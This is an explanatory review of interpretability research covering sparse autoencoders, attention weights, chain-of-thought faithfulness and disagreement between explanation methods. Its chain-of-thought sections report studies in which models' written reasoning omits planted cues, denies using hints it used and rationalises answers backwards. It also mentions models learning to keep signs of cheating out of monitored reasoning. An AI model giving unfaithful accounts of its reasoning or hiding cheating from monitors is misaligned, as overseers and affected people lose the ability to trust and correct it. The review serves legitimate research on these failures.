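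Korznikov and colleagues built such data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, making each artificial activation a sum of about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but its learned features closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true ones. A TopK autoencoder, which fixes the number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9% of the true features.

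Real features vary greatly in how often they occur, so a second dataset included some that appeared in one example out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to discover something unexpected, because rare features are more likely to have gone unnoticed.

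The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones. SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, adds correlations between features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four types of autoencoder on it, TopK again did best. Its average similarity between a true feature and the closest match was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many features could be active. For the other types, the average ranged from 0.31 to 0.50, even though they explained 77–89% of the variance. Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design from 2025 that learns features at several levels of detail, had the lowest scores.

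TopK's success didn't carry over to the tests on Gemma, where partly frozen versions remained competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data. But if, as they argue, the standard measures can't distinguish learned features from partly random ones, TopK might be finding more of the real features in Gemma without scoring better.

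## Attention weights and written reasoning as explanations of language models

Researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder separately and attach it to a language model, but the model itself produces attention weights and written reasoning while producing an answer. People may therefore assume that these show how the model reached its answer. Researchers debated this assumption for attention weights in 2019 and have had a similar debate about written reasoning since 2023.

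### Moving the attention without moving the answer

The networks in the 2019 dispute read a text in both directions and turned each word into a list of numbers, its hidden state $h_t$. An attention layer gave word $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, with all the weights summing to 1, and the network based its prediction on the weighted average:

$$\hat y=\sigma\Bigl(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Many papers highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reason for the prediction.

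Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the highlighted words were responsible for a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as the gradient or the effect of deleting a word. Moving the weights to different words should also change the prediction. In most of their tests, neither happened.

On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. Jain and Wallace also left the trained network unchanged and shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times. For one negative review in which "waste" had a high weight, shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping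 the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For the same review, the search found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01.

This can happen because each hidden state can contain information about the whole text. In an extreme case, every word's hidden state might contribute −4.6 to the score. The weighted average is then −4.6 whatever the weights are, and the output is always 0.01. Jain and Wallace suspected something like this because attention weights agreed much better with the gradient (about 0.65 on the film reviews) in simpler networks where each hidden state depended on only one word.

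They found an exception in a network that identified patients with diabetes from hospital notes. Moving the attention did change its prediction, probably because a few words in the notes revealed the diagnosis.

### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but thought the altered weights proved little, because the network would never have computed them and Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text. The average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many ways of distributing the weights are bound to give the same output.

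Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted a fairer opponent, so they trained a complete rival network $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original network $b$ while using different attention on the whole dataset. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

The first term measures how far apart the predictions are, the second measures how far apart the attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Such rivals exist for film reviews, where one rival's weights differed from the originals by an average of 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69, while its predictions differed by an average of only 0.014. But the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. For one positive review, that method put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, whereas the rival network spread substantial weight over several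 words.

They next checked whether the weights were any use to a different model. They trained a simple network that looks at each word in isolation and made it combine the words using fixed weights from elsewhere. The scores below are F1 scores, for which 1 is best:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
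| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task, and except on the anaemia data the rival's weights are much worse. But this doesn't show that the original network relied on those words. A network could compute sensible weights and then make little use of them, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found cases of this. When they trained networks with equal weights on two news datasets, the F1 score was less than 0.01 lower than with attention. They concluded that attention can't explain a prediction if the network doesn't need attention to make it.

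The rival network is also hard to interpret. If it works differently from the original, both sets of attention weights could be faithful, each to its own network. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) raises the opposite worry, that a rival that must copy the original's mistakes will tend to use similar patterns in the data, so the test may understate how different the attention could be.

Much of the dispute was about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of which words were responsible for the output. By that standard, if two incompatible accounts fit equally well, neither can be trusted. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed to a looser usage, attributed to Rudin among others, in which an explanation only has to be a plausible reconstruction. A second explanation then doesn't refute the first, and only experiments with people could show whether either is good. Wiegreffe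 and Pinter agreed that Jain and Wallace's demand made sense under the stricter standard, and said their own results should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a model.

Later work suggests that the answer varies with the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train rival networks that produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Chaszczewicz cites Serrano and Smith, who found that removing words with large gradients reversed a network's decisions more easily than removing words with high attention. She also cites Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. The latter finding weakens Jain and Wallace's first test, because a low correlation with the gradient may not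 reflect a flaw in attention.

Current language models have many layers of attention, each with several sets of weights, so no single heat map shows all of the attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared attention when a model followed an instruction beginning "Do not" with attention when it failed to. The average weight on the forbidden item was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These averages could not have been used to tell failures from successes, although averaging might hide a difference in one set of weights.

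### Planting a cue in the question

Written reasoning has no weights to shuffle, but researchers can test it by planting a cause, as in the experiments on spurious signals:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points elsewhere, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases where the answer switches to C.
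4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

If the model switched its answer to C because of the professor, written reasoning that covers only the merits of C omits a known cause of the switch.

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early test of written reasoning as an explanation in 2023. They reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for new questions as well, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

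Those models reasoned only because the prompt told them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models that developers train to reason at length before answering. When the prompt contained a planted answer, the models usually adopted and defended it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

Researchers have used several other kinds of cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* lists repeated answer positions, visual marks beside an option, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and the opinion of a user or an expert. It reports new tests with three of these on small Llama and Gemma models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a further experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with harmful or helpful hints. The published rates vary enormously:

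| Experiment | Model | Cue | How often the model mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Planted answer | about 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Planted answer | about 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | Hint that invites agreement | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | Hint that invites agreement | 59% |
| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek-R1 | Harmful hint | 94.6% |
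| Cornish and Rogers | DeepSeek-R1 | Helpful hint | under 2% |
| *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* | Three small models | Professor, metadata or black squares | 20% or less |

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate alone ranges from under 2% to 94.6%, so it makes little sense to quote a model's rate without saying what the cue was. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 suggests that training models to reason makes them disclose cues more often, though that comparison used only one kind of cue. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

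A model's written reasoning can do worse than omit a cue. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while demonstrably using it. In another case, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine equaled 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. Researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

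Models' written reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary questions, which don't contain the misleading hints used in these tests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used naturally worded prompts and found that models had systematic biases their reasoning didn't mention. The models also sometimes took clearly illogical shortcuts to an answer. Reasoning models did better than others but still had both faults.

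Which part of the text people read may also matter. Reasoning models usually write a long working text and then a shorter answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two differ in faithfulness. An applicant who receives only the final answer could miss an influence that the working text mentions.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In a cue test, researchers know one cause of the answer but not the rest of the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic went further and traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

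*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* summarises research into how a language model added two numbers. Some of the model's internal features acted like entries in a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Other features helped calculate the sum. When the model was asked how it had got the answer, however, its written explanation gave the method children learn at school of adding the digits column by column and carrying the 1.

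A network can use a rough sum to find an exact total without carrying. If one part of the network determines that the total is between 88 and 97, and another determines that it ends in 5 because 6 + 9 = 15, the total must be 95.

The model's description explains very well how to add 36 and 59. It is also what one would expect from a system that has learned from many human explanations of addition, which describe carrying and not the lookup features of a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator had the same weakness.

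But the example shows less about chain of thought than critics sometimes suggest, because the model gave its description after the answer, too late to influence the sum. If it had written out the columns first, it might have used them. The evidence for what happened inside the model also comes from a post-hoc method, and tests on small networks have shown that several incompatible circuits can fit the same behaviour. The lookup features are good evidence that the schoolbook description leaves something out, but they may also be an incomplete explanation.

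### When the answer depends on the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether models use their written reasoning at all. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Before it gave its final answer, they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it, or replaced it with dots.

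In one example from Lanham and colleagues, the written reasoning did guide the model's answer. In the question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model continued from the mistake, got 6%, and chose 4.67% from the available options.

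The written reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The model could already correctly answer 96% of the easiest science questions without writing anything, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

The model was no more accurate with dots in place of the reasoning than when it answered directly, and paraphrasing the reasoning did little harm. This suggests that the model benefited from the meaning of the text, and not merely from extra computation or a code hidden in the wording.

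These results support the best defence of chain of thought, that a model sometimes needs the text to reach its answer. A standard language model runs through a fixed number of layers for each word it writes, and the last layer's result can return to the first only as text. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down some intermediate results.

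For example, the same model added 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34 by writing down the sums of four pairs, 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then their total, 492. If the model relies on those sums, changing 140 to 150 should change its answer to 502. In that case, the written sums are part of the computation, and a reader learns something true about it from them, even if they don't show how the model added each pair.

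*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* accepts much of this. It argues that chain of thought is insufficient without further checks, and it recommends judging faithfulness task by task. It also accepts that the text can help people monitor a model. Reading the reasoning has exposed models that cheated on their tasks, although researchers have found that models can learn to keep signs of cheating out of the text.

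One limit of this defence is that a more capable model may not need to write down steps that a weaker one had to. In seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight sets of questions, written reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the model with 175 billion. In separate addition tests, larger models relied on written reasoning less, and all models relied on it less when the sums were easier. These models date from 2023, but the limit still applies because models can solve more problems without writing out the steps as they improve.

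Written reasoning can also help a model while explaining little about its answer, because the model may need the extra words but not their content. In later experiments, some models, particularly after special training, solved more problems when they could write meaningless filler first. Filler had not helped Lanham and colleagues' model. Models trained on corrupted reasoning sometimes did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning.

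Written reasoning can also be a poor explanation when the problems are hard. On questions from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition, models sometimes made nonsensical leaps and still reached the right solution. Models can also correct an error without saying so. For example, a model might write that a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 has a long side of 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step. Someone who followed the written steps would get the wrong answer, so the model must have done part of the work outside them.

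The most important limit of the argument from necessary reasoning is that many influences can affect a model's answer without any reasoning steps. A model can adopt an answer that is already in the prompt without reasoning, so the argument never implied that models would mention such cues. Similarly, a bank's model may need to write out the arithmetic for a debt ratio, but it can mark down applicants from certain postcodes without writing anything. The argument is therefore weakest for the influences that a rejected applicant has most reason to worry about.

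### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies its distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations to cue tests. No short text could report everything that happens in a large network, so an explanation that omits the cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

To test this, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that failed to mention a cue and replaced it with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered, and this happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% for one small model. In a second test, they altered a model's parameters so that it would unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then asked it to answer without reasoning. For the same small model, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the cases to which the test applied.

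But written reasoning can affect the answer and still be a rationalisation. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model's reasoning almost always stated its conclusion in the final steps. If a cue leads a model to write a bad argument that ends "so the answer is C", replacing the argument with dots may well change the answer, because the model can no longer copy C from the text. The dots test would then show that the model used the text, but the model could still have invented the argument to justify the answer the cue led it to.

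The third test used repeated sampling. If a model leaves out the cue only for lack of space, some of its attempts should include it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would mention the cue. When $c$ of the $n$ responses that followed the cue also mentioned it, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

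Gemma reached nearly 90% in 16 attempts when the cue was the professor's opinion, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made almost no difference for any model when the cue was in metadata or black squares.

The 90% counts any mention of the cue across 16 attempts, so the chance per attempt could be much lower. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 13% would be enough, because $1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89$. A person who asks a question normally gets one response, and at that rate it would usually leave the professor out. The result does show that the model can mention this cue, and the failure with metadata and black squares suggests that some omissions are not due to limited space.

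The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires a text to give the causally important factors and relate them correctly, not to report every internal step, and it cites Fleisher's argument that an idealised explanation can be good enough. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful. The remaining question is which omissions matter. Leaving out how a model multiplied two numbers is harmless for most purposes, but a cue that reversed the answer is important by any sensible standard. Calling its omission "incompleteness" doesn't make the explanation more useful to someone who needed to know about the cue.

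### Which older objections apply to written reasoning

If the bank in the loan example used a language model that wrote a page of reasoning before refusing an applicant, part of Rudin's case against surrogates wouldn't apply. The same model would write the reasoning and make the decision, so there would be no surrogate that might disagree with it in some cases.

Her complaint about missing detail does apply. The written reasoning may state an applicant's debt ratio correctly without showing how much it affected the decision, and it may not mention the applicant's postcode at all. The older worry about plausible but unfaithful explanations is stronger for written reasoning than it was for heat maps, because models write fluent reasons whether or not those reasons affected the output.

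Researchers often assume that a language model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depended on the reasoning being faithful. The figure is approximate because a language model did most of the sorting. The share showed no sign of falling between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

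The attention debate also shows that being part of the computation isn't enough to make something a good explanation. Attention weights are part of the computation, but changing them often didn't change the model's prediction. Written reasoning has one advantage over attention weights because it contains specific claims that can be tested. A highlighted word doesn't show what the network did with it, but if the bank's model writes that the applicant's missed payment decided the case, the bank can test this by removing the missed payment and running the model again.

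## Disagreement between methods and how practitioners choose

An analyst at the bank who runs both LIME and SHAP on the same refused application may get two different lists of reasons. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

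Almost all of the interviewees (24) thought that numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they didn't count different numbers as a disagreement. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the outcome. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

### Measuring disagreement

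Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. As an invented example, suppose the bank's model also uses loan size, and two methods rank its five features as follows. Features are ranked by the size of their attributions, and the sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the applicant's score.

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (−) | Income (−) |
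| 2 | Debt ratio (−) | Loan size (−) |
| 3 | Account age (+) | Account age (−) |
| 4 | Missed payment (−) | Debt ratio (−) |
| 5 | Loan size (−) | Missed payment (−) |

Four of the measures look only at the top few features, in this case the top four. The other two use the whole list.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 3 of 4 |
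| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 2 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Shared top features in the same position | 2 of 4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top features with the same sign and position | 1 of 4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that come in the same order | 6 of 10 |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.3 |

The rank correlation comes from the difference $d$ between each feature's two ranks:

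$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(0+4+0+1+9)}{5\times 24}=0.3.$$

The two lists agree on 25% to 75% of the top features, depending on which of the first four measures the analyst uses. Even 75% is weak evidence of agreement, because any two sets of four features chosen from the same five share at least three.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models for four kinds of data: COMPAS records with seven features, German loan applications with 20, news sentences, and photographs. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (SHAP's regression-based estimator), the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.

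For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. The top five features overlapped more, but two random sets of five from the seven features would share 71% of their features on average.

Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan data, which have more features, and stronger still for text. In most comparisons of the top 11 words, fewer than 10% of the words had the same rank in both explanations. About 2% would match by chance in a sentence of average length. Exact rank is a strict measure, though, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word down a place.

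For images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. Scoring regions rather than pixels may explain some of this gap, but the two pairs also use different methods.

Sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random variants of the input, but Krishna and colleagues used so many that adding more barely changed the attributions.

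### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then recruited 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. Participants who noticed a disagreement had to say which explanation they would rely on.

When KernelSHAP was one of the two methods being compared, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. In 38% of cases, they answered that it depended. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

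None of these reasons for choosing a method is evidence about the particular model. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. If the network relied heavily on race, someone who expected prior offences to matter most might discard the explanation that revealed this.

Fourteen of the 19 participants who described their own work had seen explanation methods disagree in it. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation. Five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two used measures of faithfulness. The paper's figure of 86% for those who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do therefore represents 12 people.

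It is also unclear how typical the examples were. According to the paper's main text, the researchers picked them to show various levels of agreement, but according to its appendix, they picked the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods. If the appendix is right, ordinary cases would show less agreement.

### Instability under small changes

The analyst may have trouble even with a single method, because two nearly identical applications can get quite different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching the inputs $x'$ near an input $x$ for the largest value of

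$$\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for $x$. If moving the input by 0.1 moves the attributions by 0.5, the ratio is 5. No value is ideal for every purpose, so they used the ratio only to compare methods.

LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Small changes to images of handwritten digits significantly affected the explanations from all seven methods tested, and LIME's most of all. A network recognised a bull mastiff in one photograph with probability 0.7308. For an altered version that looked the same to a person, the probability was 0.7307, but the saliency map was very different.

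The search looks for the worst nearby input, so it overstates how much explanations vary in ordinary use. But random noise that barely affected the network's predictions also dramatically changed some explanations of digits.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola questioned whether an explanation should be more stable than its model. Suppose an image classifier relies partly, and erratically, on background noise. An engineer looking for faults would want the explanation to include the noise, but someone who wants to learn about the subject of the photographs would want the noise left out.

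*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a stability guarantee for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. For both methods, the ratio above can't exceed the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise added to the input. Doubling the noise halves this limit but makes the explanation describe a wider area around the input.

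Smoothing loses information about $\min(x_1,x_2)$, whose gradient switches abruptly from one input to the other. With $\sigma=0.1$, SmoothGrad gives $x_1$ about 0.53 at $(1,\,1.01)$ and 0.47 at $(1.01,\,1)$, so it doesn't show that only the smaller input affects the output. A guarantee of local stability can still be worth this loss, because a recipient who knows that an explanation is locally stable can infer something about the model from it, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues.

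### Different answers to different questions

Methods can also disagree when all of them work correctly. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the black box $f$ around one input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ after that change. The methods differ only in their choice of $\xi$ and $\ell$.

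| Method | How it changes the input | What the user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds a vanishingly small amount of noise | What a tiny change would do |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Add a larger amount of noise | What changes do on average nearby |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input between zero and its actual value | How the output builds up from the baseline |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Switch features off | What happens when features are missing |

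These differences matter even for a model that anyone can read. Suppose a bank gives 2 points for each £1,000 of income and 5 points for each year an applicant has held her accounts. With an income of £30,000 and accounts held for seven years, our applicant gets $60+35=95$ points. The gradient is 2 for income and 5 for account age, so account age ranks first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 60 for income and 35 for account age, so income ranks first.

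Both rankings are right, because one more year would add more points than another £1,000, while income accounts for more of the points she has. The gradient's ranking also depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in pounds rather than thousands of pounds, the gradient for income would be only 0.002.

The pattern of disagreement on Krishna and colleagues' tabular data fits this account. The gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, but the first pair consistently disagreed with the second.

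Han and colleagues prove that no linear explanation of a nonlinear model can be accurate everywhere. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear explanation could achieve.

Tests that alter a model's input can settle a conflict between explanation methods only after the analyst has decided which kind of change matters. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, expecting the prediction to change little if the ranking was good. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

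This helps an analyst who knows what she wants to find out, because she can use the method that fits her question and ignore the other.

Han and colleagues also offer a general rule to prefer methods that recover the model's weights when the black box is linear. For continuous features, this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, whereas many of Krishna and colleagues' participants preferred LIME and SHAP for any tabular data. But the rule assumes that the user wants to know how the output changes when a feature changes. In the points example, it leads to 2 and 5 rather than 60 and 35, although an applicant might reasonably ask for either.

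The reply that methods disagree because they answer different questions doesn't help an applicant who receives only a ranked list. She doesn't know which question the list answers, or that the bank could have sent her a different list, which might have suited the bank less. The reply also doesn't defend every method. Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM don't fit Han and colleagues' framework, and if two runs of one method with the same settings give different results, a difference in questions can't be the reason.

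When an explanation is wrong, users have no agreed way to find out. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations. They sorted the measures into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Users also can't tell just by looking at the explanation. If a heat map highlights the snow behind a wolf, the network may be relying on the snow, or the heat map may be wrong.

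*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that lets developers control the amount of disagreement. An analyst would then find it easier to choose a method, but agreement alone wouldn't show that the explanations answered her question.

### Autoencoders that learn different features

Sparse autoencoders can disagree even when they are used to answer the same question. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two of them on activations from the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They kept the design, objective, data and data order the same and varied only the random starting weights.

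The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the 32,768 features met this standard. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

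Adding more autoencoders reduced the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Matched features were easier to describe on average, but some unmatched ones had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Larger autoencoders overlapped less between runs than smaller ones did. This counts against the explanation that each run finds a different selection because a language model has more features than an autoencoder can hold, since we would then expect larger autoencoders to overlap more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. If so, a complete list of a model's features, which some researchers hoped would guarantee its safety, may not exist.

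How many features autoencoders share also depends on their design. Autoencoders of an older type shared more features than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that smaller autoencoders of the older type shared over 90% of their features. However, TopK autoencoders recovered the most true features from Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Features that reappeared reliably carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the language model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

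Features that changed between runs still reflected the same low-dimensional structure. Similarly, two surveyors can accurately map the same field even if one uses axes that run north and east and the other uses axes that run northeast and northwest. This makes the instability less worrying for someone who only wants to reconstruct the activations, but it is still a problem for someone who names each feature and presents it as a concept the model uses.

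Training on more data makes features more reproducible, but the usual quality measures can fail to show how much data is needed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched those of the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

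Reconstruction with far less training data was close to that of the full version, and automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. A developer who looked only at these measures could publish a list of features that would mostly change with more training data. Ghosh and colleagues therefore want researchers to check that features are reproducible before making claims about them.

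### What surveys of papers and practitioners found

Two studies from 2020 suggest that many users would have struggled to notice such problems. According to Krishna and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists didn't understand interpretability tools well and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. Bhatt and colleagues surveyed uses of explanations for individual predictions, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that post-hoc tools have had little impact on developers, experts and decision-makers.

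Their 2026 position paper adds two surveys. In the first, a language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 (their table also includes one from 2025). It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability, and only 11% included a user study.

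Work on concepts, including sparse autoencoders, made up 31% of the papers, compared with 18% for feature attributions and saliency maps. The lack of definitions and user studies therefore also affects newer methods.

These percentages are rough. The language model recorded what papers claimed, not whether the claims were true. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Even an error rate of 12% is larger than both 11% figures.

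The sample also excluded conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When the researchers repeated the exercise on papers from two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language, about 20% included user studies. The language model classified half of the papers in the main sample as primarily about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as primarily about post-hoc explanations, so the results describe research on interpretability in general.

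In the second survey, 34 people who had used post-hoc methods described a recent project. As reasons for choosing a method, 52.9% cited easy implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited its popularity, and 29.4% cited rigorous research. The 24 who used feature attribution reported 16 different techniques between them. Eight of the 34 hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

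Of the 34 respondents, 15 (44.1%) didn't know how to check an explanation's quality and 26 (76.5%) said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, so at least seven gave both answers. The methods may have helped these people, because an explanation can suggest a fault that a developer then confirms in another way. But they may also have overestimated the benefit. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that Kaur and colleagues found people who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

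The sample was also small and unrepresentative. Of the 34 participants, 24 worked in universities and only six in industry, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what happens in banks or hospitals.

Another nine respondents used only inherently interpretable models. All nine said these models had helped, and seven said they had helped significantly, but three still didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. The group is too small to show that interpretable models work better, and its members may have had easier problems.

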